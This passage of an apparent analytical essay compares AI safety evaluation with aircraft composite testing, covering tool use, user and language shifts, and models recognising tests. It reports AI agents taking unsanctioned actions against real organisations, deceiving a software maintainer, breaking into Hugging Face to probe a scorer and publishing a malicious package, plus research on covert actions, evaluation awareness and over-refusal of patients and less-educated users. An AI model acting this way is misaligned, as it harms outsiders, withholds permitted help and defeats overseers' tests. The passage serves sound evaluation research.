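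*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models that take both images and text refuse less often when they use tools. It suggests that the original request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate, and that the model concentrates on reporting what the tools found. Repeating the request and image just before the final answer restored some of the refusals. If this explanation is right, part of the effect of tools comes from the added context.

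Training models with tools should help, but the developer cannot train them with every tool and scaffold that customers will use. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model trained to behave well in one scaffold may still misbehave in another, and that the developer does not control most of the scaffolds people put it in.

### Tendency and consequence

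Tools can make a model attempt unsafe things more often, and they can make each attempt do more harm. A knockdown factor measures only the change in tendency. For a given number of requests,

expected harm = requests × rate of unsafe actions × average harm per unsafe action

In an invented example, the hospital assistant proposes a wrong dose once in 10,000 requests, and staff catch 95% of the errors. The hospital then lets it enter prescriptions directly.

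| Set-up | Wrong doses per 10,000 requests | Share that reaches a patient | Wrong doses given per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Direct entry, same tendency | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Direct entry, tendency tripled | 3 | 100% | 3 |
| Direct entry, tendency tripled, software blocks 90% | 3 | 10% | 0.3 |

The knockdown factor in the second row is 1, although 20 times as many wrong doses reach patients. In the last row, the blocking software prevents most of the harm, so a tester who counted only the wrong doses that reached patients could miss that the model now makes three times as many errors. That would matter if the software failed or another hospital used the model without it.

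The same distinction applies to composites. A laminate loses the same proportion of its strength in an interior panel as in a wing, but a failure in the wing is far more dangerous. Engineers account for the importance of the part separately, and an AI safety case would also need a separate estimate of the harm an unsafe action could do with each tool. The scale of permissions suggested earlier, from read-only access to irreversible actions, mostly describes how serious the consequences could be.

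To measure a model's tendency to break rules, testers have to count all its attempts, including those that software would block. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) did this in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, using a simulated bank that prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting larger sums. They gave two older open-weight models the same prompts and rules with and without a transfer tool. Llama 3.1 70B never proposed a violation in text, but with the tool it attempted or completed one in response to 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguous ones.

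No single ratio describes these results. Llama 3.1's ratio is undefined because its baseline was zero. For Mistral 7B, the ratio was 1 for requests presented as emergencies, about 3 for requests that needed arithmetic, and 13 for requests that claimed special authority, where the baseline was one response out of 50. The two conditions also measure different things, since a model without tools can only give bad advice about a transfer. Researchers might get a better baseline by asking the model to write out the tool call it would make, then scoring both versions with the same rule.

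Yu and colleagues also compared a bank that blocked forbidden transfers with one that let them through. On the arithmetic requests, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases with the blocking bank and completed one in 41% of cases with the other. They conclude that counting only completed violations understates the risk. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the second bank was not supposed to block any transfers. Some may have failed for another reason, such as an insufficient balance.

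Cartagena and Teixeira found more direct evidence that blocking a forbidden tool call changes only the call's consequence. Their models attempted forbidden calls at about the same rate whether or not software blocked the calls. Operators can therefore reduce harm by blocking calls, but should not expect models to attempt fewer of them.

#### Live internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered this problem outside a simulation in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models worked on cybersecurity exercises with live internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to tamper with a public software project and deceive one of its maintainers. The attempt failed, and AISI has found no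 resulting real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The count of 19 overstates the number of separate failures, since most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Later agents also found and used material that an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not fully independent and a standard confidence interval for the 21% would be too narrow.

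These figures are not enough to calculate a knockdown factor for internet access, because AISI does not report matching runs without internet access and other conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. Agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain their behaviour.

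The runs also don't show whether internet access made the agents more inclined to exceed their task or only let them reach real targets when they did. AISI could investigate this by repeating the exercise with a simulated internet and comparing the number of attempts, provided that the agents treated the simulation like the real internet. AISI is still unsure how far the agents believed that the original exercise was fictional. It now plans to tighten network controls and monitor runs live, which would limit the harm an agent can do. It also plans to check that each task has a permitted solution, which might make agents less likely to look for a forbidden one.

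## How much do new users and shifted inputs change a model's behaviour?

Users decide what to tell a model, even when an operator has chosen its tools. A test prompt usually contains everything the model needs, in clear English. A real user may leave out the most important symptom when asking for medical advice, or write in a language the model handles poorly.

### Members of the public with a medical question

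Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared models alone with people using the same models. They gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios, such as a headache caused by bleeding around the brain, and asked which health service the patient needed and which conditions might be responsible. Three groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models as a baseline.

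| Task | Model alone | People using the model | Ratio of correct answers | Ratio of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | At most 0.36 | At least 12.8 |
| Choosing the right service | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | At most 0.79 | At least 1.3 |

Only part of this loss is a change in the model's behaviour. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, which is 0.72 times their rate when tested alone. Participants then named one in under 34.5% of cases, which is at most 0.50 times the models' rate in those conversations.

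The 0.72 seems to come largely from missing information. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out part of what the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a prewritten case and what a patient says the "preformulation gap", and notes that doctors close it by taking a history. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

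The rest of the loss arose because participants struggled to pick out the correct suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than the models' suggestions.

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming conditions correctly and did about equally well at choosing a service. A hospital deciding whether to offer patients an assistant should care more about this comparison than about the 0.36 figure, because its patients would otherwise use a search engine.

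The participants were acting out scenarios, without the worry or pain of real patients. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues leave open whether later gains on medical benchmarks would help real users. The baseline can also change with the format of the prompt. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well five newer models judged the urgency of patients' needs, and the pooled results differed by about 6 percentage points between exam-style prompts and messages like those a patient might write.

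### The same case from a patient and from a doctor

A user's apparent profession can change what a model tells them. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 22 clinical cases in two versions, one asked by a patient and the other by a doctor. In one case, a patient has taken alprazolam for three years and has 10 days of pills left. Stopping this sedative suddenly can cause seizures. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, and the next appointment is six weeks away. Claude Opus 4.6 warned the patient against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a prescription, but in all five runs it declined to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When a psychiatrist asked about the same case, it gave a schedule in all five runs, with a warning that 10 days was too short to be safe.

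Gringras, a physician, listed six to eight things a good answer to each case should contain and flagged those that safety training might discourage. The results below cover eight pairs and five models, with half marks for partial answers.

| Content of the answer | Given to patients | Given to doctors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that safety training might discourage | 68.9% | 82.0% | 0.84 |
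| Other items | 71.2% | 72.9% | 0.98 |

The models omitted 31% of the discouraged items for patients and 18% for doctors, so the failure rate was 1.7 times as high for patients. But the two versions also differed in wording and clinical detail, so profession alone may not explain the gap. Eight pairs are too few to show that the pattern would hold for other cases.

The size of the gap depends on which model judges the answers. On a scale of omissions from 0 (a workable way forward) to 4 (a refusal to engage), patients received answers that were on average 0.38 points worse when Claude Opus 4.6 judged them and 0.22 points worse when Gemini 3 Flash did. For Opus's own answers, the gap was 0.65 with Opus as judge and 0.06 with Gemini. For Llama 4's answers, Opus found a smaller gap (0.38) than Gemini did (0.83). Gemini's scoring rules capped the score at 1 whenever an answer offered a concrete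 next step, so a refusal that sent the patient to an emergency department counted as nearly harmless. A tester who scored only harmful statements would miss these omissions.

The results for GPT-5.2 show how a test setting can reverse a finding. The model returned blank answers to 33% of the doctors' questions in these pairs and to none of the patients', almost always after reaching the test's limit on output length. Patients got better answers than doctors by 0.52 points if blanks count as complete omissions, but worse answers by 0.41 points if blanks are excluded.

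Doctors do not always get better results than laypeople. In *ROUNDS* (2026), the user proposed a wrong diagnosis after the model had seen all the evidence. Averaged over seven models, accuracy on one set of dermatology cases was 61.0% when the suggestion came from a layperson and 34.1% when it came from a clinician. In a control with GPT-5-mini that changed only the stated source, accuracy was 71.8% for a layperson and 64.9% for a clinician, so naming a clinician multiplied accuracy by 0.90. A model may tell a doctor more but also defer more to a doctor's mistake. Bracketing therefore fails for users' expertise, because neither end of the scale is worse for every kind of failure.

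### Languages

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help fulfil it. They recorded whether the model fetched the page and, if it did, whether its answer was harmful. The models fetched the page for 46.9% of requests in English and 67.4% of those in six other languages.

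Four commercial models fetched the page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo, a Nigerian language. A general readiness to fetch pages doesn't explain the increase, because the models fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages. The effect varied greatly between models, as these four examples show.

| Model | Page fetched: English | Page fetched: Igbo | Harmful answer after fetching: English | Harmful answer after fetching: Igbo | Ratio of harmful answers per request |
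|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3% | 77.4% | 44.4% | 79.9% | 6.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 88.5% | 46.7% | 69.8% | 2.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.1% | 36.3% | 77.2% | 72.9% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 95.9% | 40.0% | 23.5% | 0.9 |

The last column is the product of the two rates for each language, and it excludes any harmful answer given without fetching the page. Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 23.6% of harmful requests in Chinese, barely more than in English, so results in one foreign language may be a poor guide to results in another.

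Llama 3.2 appears slightly safer in Igbo, possibly only because it is worse at answering, as some models were in long contexts. Nawal and colleagues audited harmless answers from four small models that had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while in 51.5% the model cited language difficulties or failed to produce a usable answer.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, and that three other models never refused a Yoruba prompt. However, some of the models understood too little Yoruba to do much harm. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well and resisted most attacks in all three, so safeguards do not have to be weaker in less common languages.

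### Less educated and vulnerable users

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) looked for similar differences between users who all wrote in English. They put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate for users described as less educated or as non-native speakers, and accuracy dropped most for users described as both.

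Claude Opus also refused to answer these less educated, non-native users almost 11% of the time, about three times its 3.61% refusal rate when there was no biography. GPT-4's refusal rate fell from 0.19% to 0.03%, and Llama 3's barely changed. The researchers or a language model had invented most of the biographies, and some were close to caricature, which may have exaggerated the effect. These models are also several generations old.

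The same answer can also be less safe for some users than for others. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a separate model rate the safety of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without information about the user, the judge rated the advice 5 out of 7. When it was told that the user was highly vulnerable, for example because of debt, isolation or chronic illness, it rated the same advice 3.

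The knockdown factor here is 1 because only the consequences for the user changed. Adding up to five personal details to the prompts gave the models a chance to adapt but did not fully close the gap. The researchers did not check the judge's ratings against a large set of human ratings, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers call a difference between test inputs and those in deployment a distribution shift. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) gives three requirements for a safety test, one of which is that its inputs represent those in deployment. Test inputs can be unrepresentative in several ways, which call for different remedies.

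The simplest is a changed mix of familiar inputs. If w is each group's share of requests and f is its failure rate, then

overall failure rate = sum of (w × f) over all groups

Suppose the hospital assistant in the earlier invented example fails on 0.1% of requests in English and 2% in Igbo. If 5% of requests are in Igbo, the overall failure rate is about 0.2%. At a hospital where 40% are in Igbo, it is 0.86%, more than four times as high. A tester who has measured the failure rate in both languages can calculate the new overall rate without another test.

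The right answer to the same input can also change. A drug regulator may lower a recommended dose after the developer has trained the model, so an answer that used to be right becomes dangerous. The right answer can also depend on where the user is. In one of Bean and colleagues' conversations, a model told a participant in the UK to call Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number. Testers will not detect this kind of shift by rerunning an old test unless someone revises the answer key, which is out of date too.

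Finally, users can send inputs unlike any the developer had, such as questions about a drug approved last month. Nobody can sample these in advance, so testers can only use a stand-in. For instance, they can keep one known group of inputs out of training and then test the model on it.

### Accuracy on the line

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published WILDS, the best-known collection of such stand-ins, in 2021, before the current generation of language models. It has ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. In one, a model learns to detect tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals and is then tested on slides from a fourth. With standard training, accuracy was about 93% on the familiar hospitals and 70% on the new one, a knockdown factor of 0.75.

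In the same year, Miller, Taori and colleagues found evidence that such losses could be predictable. For *Accuracy on the Line*, they plotted the accuracy of many models on original data against their accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, including new satellite images and photographs from new wildlife cameras, the points lay close to a straight line, whatever the type of model or length of training. The line appears when both accuracies are on a scale based on the normal distribution:

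Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, and a and b depend on the shift. Once testers know a and b from older models, they can estimate a new model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data alone. They have no equally convenient method for composites when the resin changes.

This would be a stable conversion, but not a single knockdown factor. The table uses invented values of a = 1 and b = −0.5.

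| Original accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Ratio of correct answers | Ratio of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78.3% | 0.87 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 96.6% | 0.98 | 3.4 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.996 | 4.8 |

When inputs shift, a better model keeps a larger share of its accuracy, but its failure rate rises by a larger factor. A safety case would therefore underestimate the risk if it took the factor measured on a mediocre model and applied it to a very reliable one.

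The relation also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found it much weaker for the tumour slides and for some artificial image distortions. Teney and colleagues later found real datasets on which models that did better on the original data did worse on the shifted data. A tester has to test several models on a new shift before assuming that the shift will follow a line.

#### Language models and safety

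The language results of Nawal and colleagues allow a rough check on safety behaviour. Fitting a straight line to the published rates for their ten models shows how much of the variation between models in Chinese or Igbo is explained by their English results.

| Behaviour | Explained in Chinese | Explained in Igbo |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the page for a harmful request | 84% | 50% |
| Giving a harmful answer after fetching it | 48% | 2% |

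Ten models are too few for precise estimates, and these fits use plain percentages instead of Miller's scale. Still, the English rate predicts fairly well how often a model will fetch a page for a Chinese request, but barely predicts how often it will give a harmful answer to an Igbo one. The Igbo fit is poor partly because small models became less able to answer while the commercial ones became more harmful. The fit might be better among models that understand the language equally well.

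In Bean and colleagues' medical scenarios, the models' scores on exam questions about the same conditions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by a language model, were little better as predictors. Across the scenarios, the slope between simulated and human results was 0.20 to 0.33 for choosing a service and about zero for naming conditions, compared with 1 for a perfect prediction.

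A safety score may not carry over even from one benchmark to another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* estimates the reliability of a score combining its four benchmarks at 0.25, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88, so the combined score could be useless or very good, which is too uncertain to justify converting one safety result into another.

### Which groups could testers have sampled?

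If no reliable line exists, testers have to measure each group directly, which they can do only if they think of it before release.

| Group or input | Could testers have named it? | Could they have sampled it? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who leave out symptoms | Yes | Yes, by recruiting members of the public |
| Doctors who suggest a wrong diagnosis | Yes | Yes, by varying the stated source |
| Speakers of Igbo or Yoruba | Yes | Yes, with native speakers or checked translations |
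| Less educated or non-native users | Yes | Yes, though invented biographies are a poor substitute |
| Highly vulnerable users | Partly, because many never mention their circumstances | Partly, by giving the judge a profile of the user |
| Patients at a new hospital | Only as a type | Only through other hospitals |
| Questions about a drug not yet approved | Only as a type | No |

Most of the groups with a measured loss were therefore ones that testers could have named and sampled. Languages are the clearest case, because they are easy to list. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes a joint multilingual test whose participants included representatives from Kenya, Japan and Singapore. But Anthropic ran the single-turn safety tests in its *Claude 4 1 System Card*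 only in English, as part of a shortened evaluation. Claude Opus 4.1 gave a harmless response to 98.76% of the harmful requests in those tests, but the rate could be much lower in a language like Igbo. Anthropic has since tested newer models in several languages.

The number of prompts required explains the gaps better than ignorance does. The roughly 300 prompts needed to rule out a 1% failure rate are easy to run for one group, but ten languages, three levels of education and two professions make 60 combinations, which need about 18,000 prompts. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 180,000. Testing each trait separately would take far fewer, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results suggest that the effects of traits can compound, and combining separate measurements into one limit on the failure rate requires further assumptions.

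Recruiting people costs more than writing prompts. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses for each model, across only ten scenarios. The hospital has an easier task than the developer of a general-purpose model, because it knows which languages its patients speak and can ask some of its own staff and patients to try the assistant before release. The hospital could also record each user's language and role, with consent, to recalculate the overall failure rate when the mix of users changes.

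## Do conditioning tests reproduce real service?

Engineers can check how well laboratory conditioning reproduces years of service by taking an old aircraft apart. One well-documented case is the composite horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, that Boeing certified for the 737 in 1982. Five aircraft carried it from 1984. Tomblin and Salah (2008), in *Aging of Composite Aircraft Structures*, describe the teardown of one stabiliser after 18 years and 48,000 flights, about two-thirds of its design life. They cut specimens from its skins and dried them to measure how much water the material had held.

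| | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper skin | 0.74% | 0.83% | 0.91% |
| Lower skin | 0.69% | 0.77% | 0.92% |

Boeing had designed for 1.1% moisture, a third more than the average in the upper skin and over 40% more than in the lower one. Both averages are below the 0.95% that Seneviratne and Tomblin match to the teardown, and extending their trend gives a corresponding humidity of roughly 57% to 61%. Tomblin and Salah (2010) later described the moisture as matching the predicted 1.1 ± 0.1%, although none of the skin specimens in the earlier results reached 1.0%. The individual measurements are better evidence than that one-line summary. On any of these figures, Boeing had allowed for about as much water as the stabiliser absorbed, or more.

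The structure had also aged well. Tomblin, Salah and Hoffman (2012), in *Durability and Aging of Composite Aircraft Structures*, report no significant degradation.

The wing of a Beechcraft Starship, a business aircraft, held more water after 12 years, with up to 1.07% in the upper skin and 1.29% in the lower. The wing uses a different resin, so this does not show that its designers had assumed too little water. In a full-scale test, the wing carried the highest load expected in service, both before and after a simulated 20,000 hours of flying, and its strains closely matched those from the original certification test. But certification requires 1.5 times that load, so a wing that could only just carry the certification load when new could lose up to a third of its strength and still pass the later test.

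### NASA's flight-service comparisons

*Flight Service Environmental Effects on Composite Materials and Structures* (Dexter and Baker) summarises a much larger check. From 1973, NASA and later the US Army tracked 350 composite parts on airliners, military transports and helicopters. By June 1991 the parts had flown more than 5.3 million hours in total. The researchers also left coupons on outdoor racks for up to ten years, at sites from Alaska to Brazil, and mounted others on airliners.

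Moisture data for one carbon-epoxy material allow a comparison between laboratory tests, outdoor racks and real flight. The helicopter maker Sikorsky exposed coupons to 88°C and 87% humidity and predicted saturation at 1.1% moisture. Tail rotor spars from helicopters on the Louisiana coast held just under 1.0% after nine years, but panels on a rack in Florida reached 1.40%. The five-year panels were the wettest and the nine-year panels the driest, so the weather just before collection probably affected the readings.

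The strength results agreed more closely. One test bends a short strip so that its plies tend to slide past one another, which makes the test sensitive to the condition of the resin. Strips from the outdoor panels kept between 70% and 90% of their dry strength, within 1% of the results for strips that Sikorsky had conditioned in the laboratory. Dexter and Baker conclude that they learned nothing from exposing coupons on aircraft that they could not have learned from cheaper ground racks.

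The evidence for that conclusion is stronger for ageing than for hot, wet strength. The researchers broke most of the coupons at room temperature, and in the compression tests at 82°C many failed in the grips. A good match at room temperature does not confirm a knockdown factor for a panel that is both saturated and hot.

The worst result also came early, after two years on an Aloha Airlines aircraft, when coupons of one material had lost 40% of their shear strength at 82°C. After ten years, the losses for the three materials in the comparison were only 13% to 25%, so testers who looked only at the ten-year coupons would have missed the largest loss. Dexter and Baker have no explanation for the difference. In the original study, *Environmental exposure effects on composite materials for commercial aircraft*, Hoffman and Bielawski (1991) also exposed coupons in a laboratory, but for at most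 two years.

### What a faster soak changes

A heated chamber can age a coupon in weeks rather than the years it would take outdoors, but heat can also change the resin. Curing links the resin's molecules into a network, but some of the possible links may remain unformed. Enough heat in the chamber can complete them, and a more fully cured resin usually softens at a higher temperature. The coupon would then perform better in a hot test than the part it represents, and the knockdown factor would be too mild. This is why the FAA warns against accelerating conditioning in ways that chemically alter the material.

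Service can alter the resin too. Tomblin and Salah suspect that sunlight further cured the upper skin of the 737 stabiliser. The FAA's rule is meant to make the coupon behave like the aircraft part, so engineers need to know which chemical changes happen in service as well as which the chamber causes.

The chamber also keeps humidity constant, while a real panel gains water in wet weather and loses some in dry weather. A laminate swells as it absorbs water, and repeated swelling may open tiny cracks that change how it absorbs water later. Seneviratne and Tomblin planned to measure this effect by soaking, drying and re-soaking coupons. The FAA asks for an evaluation of such cycles when earlier experience does not cover the fluctuations an aircraft will meet.

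Soaking every part to saturation makes the test conservative, especially for thick parts. A 48-ply skin takes 12.8 years to saturate at 90°F and 85% humidity, and an airliner can easily serve that long, so for the skin the main exaggeration is the constant heat and humidity. A 354-ply fitting would absorb only about 35% of the water it can hold in 30 years, so a saturated test part contains nearly three times as much water as the fitting would after that time in service.

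Even then, the average moisture can be misleading, because most of the water in the fitting would be near its surface. A failure that starts there would be in resin that is almost fully wet. Engineers who want to relax the assumption therefore need to calculate the moisture at each depth.

### What the tests missed

NASA's most useful failure data came from the 737's spoilers, which are hinged panels on top of the wing with composite skins over an aluminium structure. The researchers compared the strength of 37 used spoilers with that of 16 new ones.

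| Time in service | Corrosion | Strength compared with new spoilers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 years | Not reported | Generally within the range for new spoilers |
| 7 and 8 years | Significant | 35% lower |
| 9 years | Little or none | Equal |
| 10 years | Known damage | 22% lower |
| 10 years | None | Within the range for new spoilers |
| 15 years | Known damage | About 25% lower |
| 15 years, nearly 38,000 flight hours | Not reported | About 8% higher |

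Water had entered through cracked paint and sealant at a joint and corroded the aluminium. It then spread under the composite skin and separated the skin from the spar, a process that took about two years. A hot-wet coupon test could not have revealed this, because the coupons contained no aluminium, paint or sealant. The material factor was sound, but it did not account for damage that began at the joint.

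Sunlight also had an unexpected effect. Unpainted coupons of one carbon-epoxy material suffered surface damage from ultraviolet light and absorbed about 2.0% moisture in ten years, while two similar materials absorbed about 0.7%. Fluids may also cause unexpected damage. NASA removed a DC-10 panel made of boron fibres in aluminium after seven years because it had corroded. The panel carried a residue resembling engine oil, but the researchers never identified what had corroded it.

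People caused some of the service conditions. On the 737 stabilisers, maintenance workers had walked on a marked no-step zone, and layers of the upper skin had separated. On a DC-10, somebody left off a rudder's lightning protection strap after a maintenance check, and lightning later destroyed the skin and spar cap behind the rear spar. Testing the rudder with its strap in place would have been a fair test of the design, but the aircraft was flying without the strap.

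Weak glued joints are harder to catch because a joint whose surfaces have not bonded chemically may pass a strength test when new and then fail after long exposure. The FAA warns that even loading every finished part to the highest load expected in service may not detect such joints. *Inspection and Teardown of Aged In-Service Bonded Repairs* (Seneviratne, Tomblin and Saathoff, 2018) similarly warns that a weak bond in a repair may degrade unpredictably in use. The FAA's answer is to qualify the bonding process for long-term durability and control each step of it.

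### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a coupon, a language model may detect signs of a test, such as an implausible company name or an obvious temptation, and respond differently.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reports that evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. The study also tested a form of training meant to stop covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the researchers found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they are aware of being tested, so they could not rule out that this awareness accounted for part of the fall.

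A simple formula shows how much this could matter. If a is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, then

measured failure rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

If the model never fails when it recognises a test, never mistakes real use for a test, and is equally likely to recognise any of the test requests, the real failure rate is the measured rate divided by 1 − a, where a is the share of test requests it recognises.

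| Tests the model recognises | Real failure rate relative to measured rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 |
| 20.6% | 1.26 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

At 20.6%, awareness would hide about a fifth of the failures, a small error compared with some of the effects of language or conversation length. By the same reasoning, awareness could explain all of o3's improvement only if the model recognised the test in at least 97% of the runs in which it would otherwise have acted covertly. That seems unlikely, but testers can't rule it out by reading the model's written reasoning, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. It may also be best at recognising tests that use the most dangerous requests, which often look the most artificial, and the table would then understate the problem for those requests.

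Test awareness can also make a condition appear to have a knockdown factor when it has none. Suppose a model fails on 10% of dangerous requests when it does not recognise a test, and never fails when it does. If it recognises half of the short prompts as tests but only a tenth of the long conversations, testers will measure failure rates of 5% and 9%. They would report that long conversations raise the failure rate by a factor of 1.8, although length has no effect when the model does not recognise the test. They would need to estimate awareness separately in each condition before attributing the difference to length.

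Awareness of being tested does not always improve behaviour either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. An agent with no score to earn would not have had that motive. Besides hiding misbehaviour that would occur in ordinary use, a test can therefore cause misbehaviour that would not occur there.

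#### How much evidence is left?

Kaur provides a way to estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested weakens the evidence from a clean result. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign of attacks produces harmful output from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because 0.10 divided by 0.90 is one-ninth. If the unsafe model instead recognises half of such campaigns and behaves well during them, the campaign succeeds 45% of the time, and a clean result reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.6.

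Testers can measure the 90% only by running the campaign on a model they know has the fault, which Kaur calls a positive control. But if the control model doesn't try to hide its fault and the model under test does, the campaign will look more sensitive than it is. A better control would be a model deliberately trained to behave well under test and badly otherwise.

### Tests built from real use

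Safety tests may be easy to recognise partly because they look unlike ordinary use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of text similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against one another but only about 0.06 against the real queries.

Some of that gap is intended, since most people do not ask chatbots for help with crimes. Kaur points out that the queries represent ordinary traffic rather than deliberate attacks, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks. The test sets could still resemble what attackers write, even if they differ greatly from ordinary use.

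Testers can reduce the gap by building tests from stored conversations. They remove personal details, replay a conversation up to a chosen message, and let the new model write the next reply. These tests contain real spelling mistakes, missing information and changes of subject, and should have fewer signs that they are tests. They also reproduce the mix of requests in real service, so testers don't need to weight the overall failure rate any further.

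Replay works less well in long conversations because the stored user messages are replies to the old model, and a user might have said something else to the new one. If the new model asks a question, the next stored message will not answer it. Testers can score one reply fairly, but replaying ten stored messages in a row produces a conversation that no user would have had. Tools cause a similar problem because the new model may request a file or search result that the old one never requested.

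Rare failures also remain hard to find. If a model fails on one in 10,000 ordinary requests, a sample of 9,089 has about a 40% chance of containing no failures. An operator with millions of stored conversations can use a larger sample, but a person or an automated grader must then judge every reply.

To check such a test the way NASA checked its outdoor racks, a developer would record the predicted failure rate before release and score a random sample of real replies afterwards. The same judge would have to produce both scores using the same rules. A test that predicted the overall rate well could still miss a new kind of failure, just as the coupons predicted the strength of sound spoilers but not of corroded ones. The developer would therefore need to compare each type of failure separately and look for types the original rules did not cover.

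### When the test condition is not what testers believe

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) lists misconfigured network boundaries among the failures that recent incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI have revealed.

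Besides harming outsiders, such a mistake spoils the measurement. Testers who think the simulation is closed will record the result as coming from a closed simulation, when the model actually had live internet access. If they compare it with a baseline from a properly closed system, any difference will include the effect of the open connection. The result may still be useful because it shows what the model does when it can reach real targets, but only after someone discovers that the connection was open.

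Materials laboratories guard against this by measuring the condition directly. Technicians weigh a traveller to confirm that the chamber has soaked the coupons, and attach a thermocouple to check the temperature instead of relying on the chamber's setting. AI testers could do the equivalent by trying to reach an outside address from within the test system before each run and checking network records afterwards. Lu recommends an independent verifier that checks whether restrictions on access to live systems work, and checks again when the configuration changes.

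A correct configuration can also differ from deployment on purpose. Lu notes that evaluators may relax some safeguards to see behaviour that the safeguards would normally suppress. This resembles testing a laminate without its paint, which gives useful information about the material, but engineers must account for the effect of the paint before they draw conclusions about the aircraft.

### Kaur's three requirements in both fields

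Kaur asks whether a test has enough trials, whether its inputs represent deployment, and whether good results extend beyond the items tested. Composite testing does not fully meet all of these criteria either.

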